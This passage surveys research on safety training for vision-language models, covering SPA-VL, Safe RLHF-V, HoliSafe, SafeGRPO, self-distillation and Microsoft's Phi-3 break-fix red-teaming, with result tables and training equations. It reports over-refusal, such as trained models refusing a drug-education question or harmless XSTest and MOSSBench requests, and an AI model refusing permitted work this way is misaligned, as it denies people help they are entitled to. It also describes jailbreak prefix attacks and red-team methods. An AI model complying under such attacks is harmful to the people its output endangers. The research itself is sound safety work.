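This difference matters for SPA-VL because most of its answers come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling pairs from the reference model. If that isn't possible, they suggest first training that model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. The training details for SPA-VL don't include this step.

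### Safety and helpfulness after training

The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers froze the image encoder and trained the projector and the language model for one pass through the data. They also applied DPO to two other open models, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer. All figures in the table are percentages of harmful answers. MM-SafetyBench combines harmful questions with generated pictures or pictures of text, while the AdvBench columns use text alone.

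| Model (7 billion parameters) | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench | AdvBench, told to begin "Absolutely, here's" | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.5% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 44.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with DPO | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with PPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 14.3% | 1.9% | 72.7% | 7.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer | 16.2% | 5.4% | 97.9% | 26.0% |
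| InternLM-XComposer with DPO | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The trained models did about as well on these tests as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, which were leading closed models at the time. Training with LoRA, which uses less compute, was less effective. With LoRA, DPO on 30,000 pairs lowered LLaVA's HarmEval rate to 14.0% rather than zero.

LLaVA's starting figure of 98.1% on AdvBench is hard to believe. Zong and colleagues measured 6.5% for the same model on almost the same prompts, even though they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. Human checkers agreed with more than 99% of the AdvBench grades in the SPA-VL study, so grading is probably not the cause. A difference in prompt format seems more likely. The improvement on plain text requests could be much smaller than the table suggests. The results for Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer, which already refused most of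 those requests, are a better guide to it.

Training on more preference pairs also made LLaVA more helpful. On 100 ordinary requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, its score rose from about 51 after training on 100 pairs to 70 after training on 90,000, with both DPO and PPO. On HelpEval, GPT-4V compared the trained models' answers with its own. Where both answers were safe, the PPO model won 71.0% of the time and the DPO model 50.6%. HelpEval comes from the same process as the training data, so this isn't evidence that a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA was generally more helpful than GPT-4V.

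Zhang and colleagues report no significant decline in general ability, which is true of most of the eight tests they ran. The clearest exception is POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The DPO model from the table fell from 85.9 before training to 78.6, while the model trained with PPO on the full data lost less than four points.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal with a test such as XSTest, but their examples suggest that it increased. In one, a picture shows a dog next to a sign about having eaten someone's pretzels, and the question is what should be done to the dog. The DPO model trained on 30,000 pairs began by declining to give advice, and the corresponding PPO model treated the question as one about mistreating animals. With 90,000 pairs, the DPO model gave sensible advice about watching the dog for signs of illness. Another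 question is which illegal drugs do the most lasting damage to users. The original LLaVA named heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine and warned about overdoses, while the DPO model refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues present this as reduced harm, but LLaVA's answer is information that a drug-education leaflet would contain.

### How much data, and from which models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different amounts of data. These are the results for DPO:

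| Training pairs | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench with the added order | HarmEval | Helpfulness score (Anthropic data) | HelpEval wins against GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9% | 99.6% | 43.4% | 51.0 | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 96.7% | 26.0% | 58.5 | 35.7% |
| 5,000 | 4.5% | 40.0% | 1.9% | 64.0 | 42.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 63.0 | 40.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.5 | 45.7% |
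| 90,000 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 70.0 | 50.6% |

Most of the safety improvement came as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. The DPO model in the main results used 30,000, and tripling that made it slightly less safe on two of the tests, though the differences could easily be due to chance. More data mainly made the model more helpful. A developer who only wants basic refusals could use a small part of SPA-VL, but the dog example suggests that the rest helps limit over-refusal.

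Drawing answers from more varied sources also made the trained model safer. The researchers trained three models on about 10,000 pairs each, using answers from the three safest sources, the five least safe, or all twelve. When told to begin their reply with "Absolutely, here's", the models gave harmful answers to 65.4%, 60.8% and 6.5% of requests respectively. If both answers in a pair are safe, the model gets no example of what to avoid, and if both are unsafe, it gets no good answer to favour. The jailbroken Gemini, whose answers MD-Judge flagged 49% of the time, was therefore useful as a source of rejected answers.

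### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

For the harmful question about the shelf of cleaning products, an answer that names the bottles follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who has to pick one "better" answer must weigh following the instruction against safety, and the label doesn't record how they weighed them.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University study of text models, instead asked annotators to judge separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to images and built a dataset for it, BeaverTails-V. The researchers collected pictures in 20 categories of harm from the search engine Yandex and filtered them by hand. An open model wrote eight prompts for each picture, and several others supplied answers. To get varied pairs, the researchers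 picked one answer at random and matched it with the one least similar in meaning.

Every pair in BeaverTails-V has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The dataset also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe, and rates each answer's safety from −3 to +3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and an answer that also warns and explains gets 2 or 3. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the dataset for training, reports about 30,000 pairs, plus roughly 590 for testing.

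Ji and colleagues also wanted a new dataset whose pictures contributed more to harmful answers than SPA-VL's did. When they sent SPA-VL's questions to Qwen2-VL, 10.8% of the answers were harmful with the pictures and 4.0% without. For BeaverTails-V, the figures were 27.6% and 3.6%, a much larger difference. With LLaVA-1.5, however, the pictures raised the share of harmful answers nearly as much in SPA-VL (18.8 percentage points) as in BeaverTails-V (21.6).

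### Constrained training

Safe RLHF-V trains two models on these labels. The reward model $R$ learns to score helpfulness from pairs, just as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The cost model $C$ scores harm, and its loss has two parts:

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_s)\big)\right] - k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_s C(y_s)\big)\right]$$

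In each pair, $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the safer one. The first part trains the cost model to rank them. The second part, weighted by the constant $k$, makes zero the dividing line between harmful and harmless answers, which ranking alone would not do. In this part, $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, which pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

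Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, their accuracies rose to 86.3% and 80.4%.

The vision-language model then trains to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b$$

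$J_R$ is the average reward of the model's answers, $J_C$ is their average cost, and $b$ is the limit. To enforce the limit, the training gives each answer a combined score of $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm, and it changes as training goes on:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves. As an illustration, take $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$, $b = 0$ and a cap of 2. Early in training the average cost is 3, above the limit, so the price rises:

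$$\lambda = 0.5 + 0.2 \times (3 - 0) = 1.1$$

After more training the average cost has fallen to −0.5, and the price comes down slightly:

$$\lambda = 1.1 + 0.2 \times (-0.5 - 0) = 1.0$$

For example, a detailed harmful answer might have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a refusal a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With the initial weight of 0.5 on cost, the harmful answer scores 2.5 and the refusal 1.0, so training favours the harmful answer. When the weight reaches 1.1, the scores are 0.7 and 1.6, so training favours the refusal.

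Ji and colleagues added the cap because training sometimes collapsed without it. In their runs, the multiplier rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while harmful answers became rarer, then fluctuated before falling to zero. Their appendix also gives a different update rule, on a logarithmic scale and without a cap, which appears to come from the earlier text-only method.

The limit applies to the average cost, not to the cost of each answer. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues chose an average because guaranteeing the safety of every possible answer is too difficult with reinforcement learning. They could make the limit stricter, and did so after the first round. Limiting only the average is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because attackers can retry as often as they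 like.

### Gains and baselines

Ji and colleagues report that Safe RLHF-V improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. These figures are based on win rates, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, not on how many answers were harmful. An unchanged model would have a win rate of 50%, so a gain of 34% seems to mean a win rate of about 67%.

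Safe RLHF-V trained LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and tested them on five datasets. Safety win rates ranged from 53.4% to 85.2%, and helpfulness win rates from 57.8% to 87.3%. All were above 50%, so both measures improved in every case, though sometimes only a little.

The baselines included DPO and PPO trained on one kind of label at a time. Some of these were far better than Safe RLHF-V on safety alone. On the BeaverTails-V test, LLaVA-1.5 trained by PPO on only safety labels had a safety win rate of 95.7%, against 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V. DPO on only helpfulness labels made the model clearly less safe, with a win rate of 23.5%. Training on only safety labels could also reduce helpfulness. After DPO on these labels, LLaVA-1.6 had a helpfulness win rate of 43.1% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 70.4% for Safe RLHF-V. Other baselines, including LLaVA-RLHF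 and RLHF-V, did little for safety, which is unsurprising for these two because they mainly target hallucination.

### Is a single mixed label worse?

None of those baselines used a single label that combines helpfulness and safety, so the experiment does not test the main argument for separating them. Dai and colleagues came closer to testing it, with text data. They asked annotators for one overall preference between answers from their first round, then trained a model on those preferences with ordinary PPO. Annotators agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The researchers' approval rate for the annotators' work fell from at least 90% to below 80%. The model became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

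This is reasonable evidence that people find two narrow questions easier than one broad one, but weaker evidence about training, because the two models differed in both the labels and the training method. In a second experiment that isolated the method, Dai and colleagues kept the separate labels but fixed the weight on harm at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the middle values did worse than the moving multiplier. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with images. Their results were very sensitive to the fixed weight chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. So part of the advantage of Safe RLHF comes from the moving multiplier, which could not work without a separate measure of harm.

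SPA-VL is the best counterexample. It has a single label for each pair, and models trained on it became both safer and more helpful. This is probably because GPT-4V didn't have to balance the two goals when it labelled the pairs. It always put safety first and used helpfulness only to break ties. But under this rule, a slightly safer refusal beats a much more helpful answer, which would encourage the kind of refusal in the drug example. The label also doesn't show whether an answer won on safety or on helpfulness, so a developer who wants a different balance has to label the pairs again, whereas with separate labels they can change the limit and retrain.

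A single label with a clear order of priorities therefore seems enough to teach basic refusals. Separate labels are more useful to a developer who wants to control over-refusal, if the cost model is accurate. Neither *SPA-VL* nor *Safe RLHF-V* compares the two kinds of label on the same images and answers.

### What automated labels bring with them

Automated labels make datasets of this size affordable, but they reflect the standards of the labelling model. GPT-4V and Gemini reflect their developers' ideas of what is harmful, and a model trained on their choices will tend to pick up those ideas, including any excess caution. The safety scale in BeaverTails-V similarly rewards lecturing, because it rates a refusal with warnings above a plain one. GPT-4o appears to have labelled the answers for *Safe RLHF-V*, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "human feedback".

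Labelling models also have biases. *SPA-VL* mentions in its appendices that GPT-4V tended to choose its own answer over an equally helpful one. GPT-4V wrote none of SPA-VL's training answers, but Gemini wrote some, and Gemini also judged the pairs that GPT-4V refused, so the most harmful cases went to a model that may favour its own answers. Chosen answers are also about a fifth longer than rejected ones, although the labelling instructions were to ignore length. Good refusals with explanations may simply be longer, but a model trained on these pairs could still learn to favour length itself.

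Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4V's judgments with people's on 530 pairs of answers for each type of question, and the two agreed 94% to 98% of the time. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another only 62% to 69% of the time. SPA-VL's pairs were probably easier, since the two answers came from sources with different safety records and Zhang and colleagues had dropped every pair on which GPT-4V contradicted itself. The high agreement suggests that careless errors are unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about borderline cases.

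Mistakes are harder to detect when the same model helps produce the training data and grades the result. MD-Judge helped to select SPA-VL's answers and later graded the trained models on HarmEval, and GPT-4o graded the Safe RLHF-V models after apparently labelling their training data. If the judge wrongly classifies some kind of answer as safe, the trained model learns to give that answer and the test counts it as a success. Human labels have a milder version of this problem. Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, and all 70 had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time.

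## Teaching reasoning models to judge an image and a request together

In the harmful examples of VLGuard and SPA-VL, the request or the picture is usually harmful on its own. It is harder to judge a picture and a question that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, someone might photograph wild mushrooms and ask how to cook them. A recipe could lead to a poisoning, because a photograph can't establish that the mushrooms are edible. Conversely, a screenshot of men with rifles and the question "How do I kill the one on the left?" both seem alarming, but a model that recognises the screenshot as a video game can tell that the request is harmless.

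Careful instructions alone don't solve this problem. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested how well models judge pictures and text jointly. Changing the instructions cut the share of borderline requests that Google's Gemini 1.5 wrongly blocked from 62.4% to 10.4%, but it also cut the model's refusals of clearly unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%. The model had become more permissive overall and was no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Other researchers have therefore tried to train models to work out what a picture and a request mean together.

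### The five combinations in HoliSafe

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that merged two models, sorted image-text pairs into five combinations in *HoliSafe*. Their dataset has 6,689 images and 14,246 requests with replies, written by GPT-4o. They set aside 4,031 of the pairs as a test and used the rest to train several open models, including LLaVA-1.5.

The table gives an invented example of each combination and the failure rates of four versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. In the first four rows, a failure is any response other than a refusal. In the last row, it is a refusal or an otherwise unsuitable answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses.

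| Combination | Example | No safety training | VLGuard | SPA-VL | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image, unsafe request | A man hiding a phone in his jacket in a shop: "How do I do this unseen?" | 78.6% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe image, safe request | The same photograph: "Can you explain how this works?" | 70.9% | 63.7% | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Safe image, unsafe request | An ordinary shop: "What is easiest to steal here?" | 75.9% | 27.8% | 18.6% | 0.7% |
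| Both safe, harmful together | Wild mushrooms: "How should I cook these?" | 91.2% | 47.9% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Both safe, harmless together | A packet of supermarket mushrooms: "How should I cook these?" | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Training on VLGuard or SPA-VL helped most where the wording was harmful, and did little for innocent questions about harmful pictures. The model trained on HoliSafe did much better, but the test came from the same source as its training data, and the model also had a small built-in classifier that labels harmful images. SIUO is a fairer comparison because it is a separate test, made up of harmless-looking pairs of images and requests that can lead to harmful answers. On SIUO, the HoliSafe model's share of safe answers rose from 21.6% to 60.5%, compared with about 43% for the other two trained models.

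The failure rates also depend on the judge. The HoliSafe model's failure rate on safe requests about unsafe images was 43.7% with GPT-4o as the judge, nearly double the rate with Claude as the judge.

A bigger problem is that HoliSafe requires the model to refuse whenever the image or the request is unsafe. If a shopkeeper sent the photograph of the thief and asked what to do next, only a refusal would count as correct. HoliSafe therefore has no category for pairs whose parts look alarming separately but are harmless in combination, such as the video game question. Its low over-refusal rates were measured only on pairs with nothing alarming in them. MOSSBench is a better test of over-refusal because its 300 requests are harmless but contain something alarming.

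The effect on general ability was small on average. Across six models, the mean score on four tests changed by between −1.2 and +0.3 points. Some losses were larger on one of those tests, MMMU, which has university-level questions. Two Gemma 3 models fell by 3.6 and 4.9 points on it.

### Written reasoning instead of fixed refusals

Three further experiments tried to teach this kind of judgment more directly. Each started from a model that its developer had already released, so the results do not show what the developer did before release. For example, someone who downloads Qwen3-VL from Alibaba gets none of the extra training described below. Outsiders did this work, with the partial exception of the first experiment. Three of its four authors belong to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops InternVL, though they too worked from the public version.

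In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested what a model learns from fixed refusals. They trained InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard and tested it on MSSBench, which pairs the same ordinary question with two pictures, one where the model should simply help and one where it should warn of a danger. Training raised the share of dangerous situations the model handled correctly from 3.0% to 60.3%, but lowered the share of safe ones from 99.7% to 63.3%.

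Despite this apparent gain in judgment, the model's refusals evidently had little to do with what the pictures showed. When the researchers replaced the pictures in the safe situations with a blank white image, the model refused 48.7% of the questions, slightly more than the 42.5% it had refused with the real pictures.

Ding and colleagues blamed the replies in VLGuard, most of which are short refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". They built a new dataset, Multi-Image Safety, with about 4,000 training examples. Each has two pictures and a question that connects them. A camera and a bedroom, for instance, are harmless separately but can imply secret filming. A larger InternVL model wrote the replies in three steps:

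1. Describe what is in both pictures.
2. Work out what risk arises when the question combines them.
3. Give a safe response that follows from this reasoning.

The researchers trained InternVL2.5-8B to reproduce these replies, along with 500 ordinary questions and answers. They also tried two variations. In one, they kept VLGuard's images and requests but had the larger InternVL model rewrite the refusals to include reasons. In the other, they had GPT-4o rewrite the Multi-Image Safety replies to begin with "I'm sorry".

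| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | Safe answers on SIUO | Dangerous situations handled (MSSBench) | Safe situations handled (MSSBench) | General ability, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 24.9% | 3.0% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| VLGuard, fixed refusals | – | 60.3% | 63.3% | – |
| VLGuard, refusals with reasons | 64.2% | 35.4% | 88.3% | 58.5% |
| Multi-Image Safety | 71.3% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 61.3% |
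| Multi-Image Safety, "I'm sorry" | 68.3% | 72.7% | 43.7% | 59.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that stock refusals cause over-refusal, because they use the same pictures and questions and differ only in the replies. Just adding written reasoning to VLGuard also produced most of the gain on SIUO, so the reasoning seems to matter more than the use of two pictures.

On the dataset's own tests, the attack success rate fell from around 80% to less than 1%. The same process produced the training and test questions, though, so SIUO and MSSBench are better guides to how the model would do elsewhere. On MSSBench, it still mishandled 60% of the dangerous situations. The gains also varied between models. With MiniCPM-V 2.6, the share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 18.0% to 38.3%, less than the 49.7% reached with the rewritten VLGuard.

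Ding and colleagues say that their training preserves general ability "without any trade-offs", which is roughly true of the averages. But their appendix shows that over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 5.7% to 20.3%, which is far below VLGuard's 87.3% but still a substantial increase. The drop on safe MSSBench situations is partly due to a quirk in the grading. In one case, the picture showed a child with a tennis racket, and the question asked how to improve one's grip. The model gave useful advice and mentioned protective gear, but the judge marked the answer wrong because it included a warning.

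### How group-relative reinforcement learning works

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, scores each of a model's replies against its other replies to the same question. For a question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a scorer gives each answer $o_i$ a reward $r_i$. The training then calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average:

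$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, but this method uses the group average instead.

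Four sampled answers to the earlier wild mushroom example each get 0 or 1 for safety and 0 or 1 for helpfulness. The table compares two ways of combining the scores.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Advantage (sum) | Product | Advantage (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a recipe with no warning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Only refuses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Explains that a photograph can't confirm the species, then gives methods for mushrooms known to be edible | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
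| Says the mushrooms look edible but gives no method | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the scores are added, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the third answer has an advantage of $(2-1)/0.71 = 1.41$. The dangerous recipe and the bare refusal both score the average, so the training neither encourages nor discourages them. Multiplying the scores puts both below average, because an answer then has to be both safe and helpful to score above zero.

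The model's weights then change to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term raises the probability of answers with positive advantages. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises large departures from the reference model, as PPO does.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that always refuses has no better answer of its own to learn from, so the method works only if the model already produces a good answer now and then.

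### SafeGRPO: checking the model's reasoning with rules

The mushroom example treats the scores as given. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), from Wuhan University and the electronics company Xiaomi, tried to create an answer key for safety. They took about 3,000 image-request pairs, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and had GPT-5 rate the safety of the image, the text and the combination from 0 to 10. Ratings of 0 to 3 became "unsafe" and ratings of 7 to 10 became "safe". They discarded everything in between, along with any pair that GPT-5 rated with low confidence.

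The model in training describes the picture, labels the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe, and then answers or refuses. It writes eight attempts at each request, and fixed rules calculate the reward:

$$R = F \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

$F$ is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

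Suppose a model correctly labels the text and the combination, mislabels the image, and rightly refuses a harmful request. Its reward is $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.875$. If it gave the same labels but answered the request, its reward would be 0.375. A refusal earns nothing if the model mislabels the combination, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

Rong and colleagues call the method "self-rewarded", but rules that compare the model's labels with GPT-5's do the scoring, not the model itself. The rules detect refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe", so they don't measure helpfulness. A useless answer to a safe request gets full marks if it contains none of these words. A good answer to the question about which cleaning products never to mix might well contain "unsafe", and would then count as a refusal.

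The researchers trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They compared the results with those of VLGuard and Think-in-Safety, which fine-tunes a model on written safety reasoning. These are the results for the larger model. The safety scores are average ratings from 0 to 100, so they are not comparable with the shares of safe answers reported above.

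| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Safety score, three attack tests | Safety score, SIUO | Over-refusal, MOSSBench | General ability, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0% |
| VLGuard | 97.0 | 90.5 | 95.0% | 16.9% |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 88.8 | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8% |

SafeGRPO improved safety without increasing over-refusal or reducing general ability. Results were similar for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose over-refusal rate fell from 27.0% to 24.3%. VLGuard supplied both training data and one of the three attack tests, but the researchers did not train on SIUO or MOSSBench.

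The comparison exaggerates the damage from fixed refusals. Rong and colleagues say that much of the collapse in general ability after VLGuard training happened because the model stopped giving answers in the expected format. VLGuard's replies also contain no reasoning, so they are a poor fit for a reasoning model. When Ding and colleagues added reasoning to the replies and trained another reasoning model, MiMo-VL-7B, on them, its score on a general test fell from 69.8% to 49.1%, which is a large loss but much smaller than the one in the SafeGRPO study.

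Rong and colleagues discarded the uncertain pairs, which made the labels more reliable but left out the requests that most need judgment. The request about wild mushrooms could easily be one of them, since the right response depends on something the photograph doesn't show. Because the only possible actions are refusing and answering, there is also no option to help only under a stated condition.

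### Requiring safety and helpfulness in the same answer

Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, tried to teach models to give this sort of conditional answer. Their measure, joint success, counts an answer only if it scores 3 for safety, the maximum on a scale from −3 to 3, and at least 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. Because the same answer must meet both thresholds, a model can't make up for harmful answers to some requests by needlessly refusing others.

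They used a different training method, on-policy self-distillation, with two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and receives private notes about the picture and the request. The other, the student, sees only the picture and the request and writes a single answer. At each position in that answer, the teacher calculates which words it would consider likely next, and the student learns to match it:

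$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid v, x, z, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid v, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $v$ is the picture, $x$ is the request, $z$ is the set of notes, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the student's answer before position $t$. $T$ is the answer's length, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student gets feedback on every word, whereas GRPO gives one score to the whole answer. After training, the student works without the teacher or the notes.

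The results depended heavily on the quality of the notes. Deng and colleagues first gave the untrained teacher notes from an existing dataset, which often contained guesses about hidden bad motives. The share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and joint success fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. They then had other models write new notes that recorded only what the picture and words supported, what remained uncertain and which innocent explanations were plausible. With these notes, joint success reached 41.7%. It was only 23.3% with notes of the same kind taken from unrelated requests, so the benefit came from the notes' content and not from a general reminder about safety.

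The main training used 1,447 pairs with the new notes and 2,500 ordinary conversations. The table shows joint success for the trained model, the original model and three other methods that Deng and colleagues applied to the same model.

| Test | No added training | VLGuard | SPA-VL | SafeGRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe | 43.9% | 40.8% | 50.3% | 45.4% | 53.5% |
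| BeaverTails-V | 31.0% | 8.5% | 44.0% | 30.5% | 49.0% |
| MSSBench | 39.0% | 32.5% | 35.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| MOSSBench | 29.3% | 8.0% | 36.3% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |

In one test case, the original model stated that the mushrooms in a photograph were death caps, a deadly species, although the picture did not establish this. The version trained on VLGuard refused to give any cooking advice. The self-distilled model answered that it couldn't identify the species and that some mushrooms are deadly, then described roasting and other cooking methods for mushrooms the user knew were safe. This answer would fail under HoliSafe's rule for harmful combinations because it doesn't refuse.

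Joint success has the opposite bias, because a bare refusal rarely earns 2 points for helpfulness, even when the request is plainly harmful and refusing would be acceptable. This probably explains VLGuard's 0.3% on MM-SafetyBench, and it makes all the models look worse on that benchmark when measured by joint success than by attack success rate. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also helped write the training notes, so its scores may favour answers that match its own standard for a good response.

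Self-distillation beat SPA-VL's preference training by 3.2 points on SIUO and HoliSafe, but by only 0.7 points on MOSSBench, which is about two answers out of 300. It also needed far less safety data than SPA-VL, which used 30,000 preference pairs. Training took 8 hours on one GPU, compared with 41 for SafeGRPO, which generates eight answers to every request. The model largely kept its general ability, with its score falling from 64.0% to 62.3% on one test and rising from 32.0% to 39.0% on another. Without the ordinary conversations, the score on the first test fell to 52.4%.

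SafeGRPO barely improved on the original model in this comparison, in sharp contrast to the results in its own paper. But the retest differed from the original work. Deng and colleagues applied their own adaptation of SafeGRPO to a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, and they tested it without asking for the safety labels that SafeGRPO trains a model to produce. The result is weak evidence against SafeGRPO on Thinking models, but it suggests that the gains depend on the model, the prompt and the measure. The gains from self-distillation also varied between models. On a LLaVA model, joint success on SIUO and HoliSafe rose from 40.9% to 44.1%, a third of the improvement on Qwen3-VL. The same model's joint success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 12.3% to 12.8%.

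## Microsoft Phi: safety training for text, images and speech

Outsiders ran most of the experiments described so far, on models that were already public. Microsoft did its own safety post-training on Phi, its family of small open-weight models, before release and published much of the procedure. The first Phi-3 models came out in April 2024 with 3.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest could run on a phone. A model on a phone may run without a guard model, so its own refusals matter more. Later versions added images and then speech, and Microsoft had to extend its safety training to each.

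### The break-fix cycle

Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a procedure that Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle. One team trains the model, a separate team tries to make it misbehave, and the failures guide the next round of training. Each round has five stages:

1. Curate data: the training team gathers public safety datasets, has GPT-4 rewrite answers in them, and adds new examples of its own.
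2. Train: it mixes the safety data with ordinary data, and uses the mixture in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training with DPO.
3. Evaluate: it trains several versions on different mixtures and runs automated tests of safety and general quality on each. The best become release candidates.
4. Red-team: Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the candidates.
5. Find failures: the test results and the red team's reports determine what data to add next.

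Suppose the red team finds that a candidate model refuses harmful questions about cleaning products but answers similar ones about garden pesticides. The training team would write examples about pesticides, train again and send the next candidate back to the red team.

The red team worked independently of the training team. It took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard. These did not always match the categories in the training data, so the red team could find problems that the training team had not planned for. Testers played two kinds of user: an ordinary person who asks for harmful content directly, and someone with moderate skill who uses publicly known workarounds. Software produced and scored many of the prompts, and people checked the scores. The paper credits 12 people from the model team, 17 from the red team and two from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. It doesn't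 give their hours, but few university groups could assign that many people to safety.

### Results for the text models

Haider and colleagues compared the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of safety training, using prompts from the red team. The share of harmful answers fell by 75% on average. This is good evidence that the training fixed many of the problems the red team had found, but weaker evidence about new problems, because the red team's findings also shaped the training data. Haider and colleagues say that a single round would not have been enough, but they give no figures for a model after one round, so the comparison doesn't show how much the additional rounds helped.

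The XSTest questions give a more independent check, and they cover over-refusal too.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7 billion) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
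| Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

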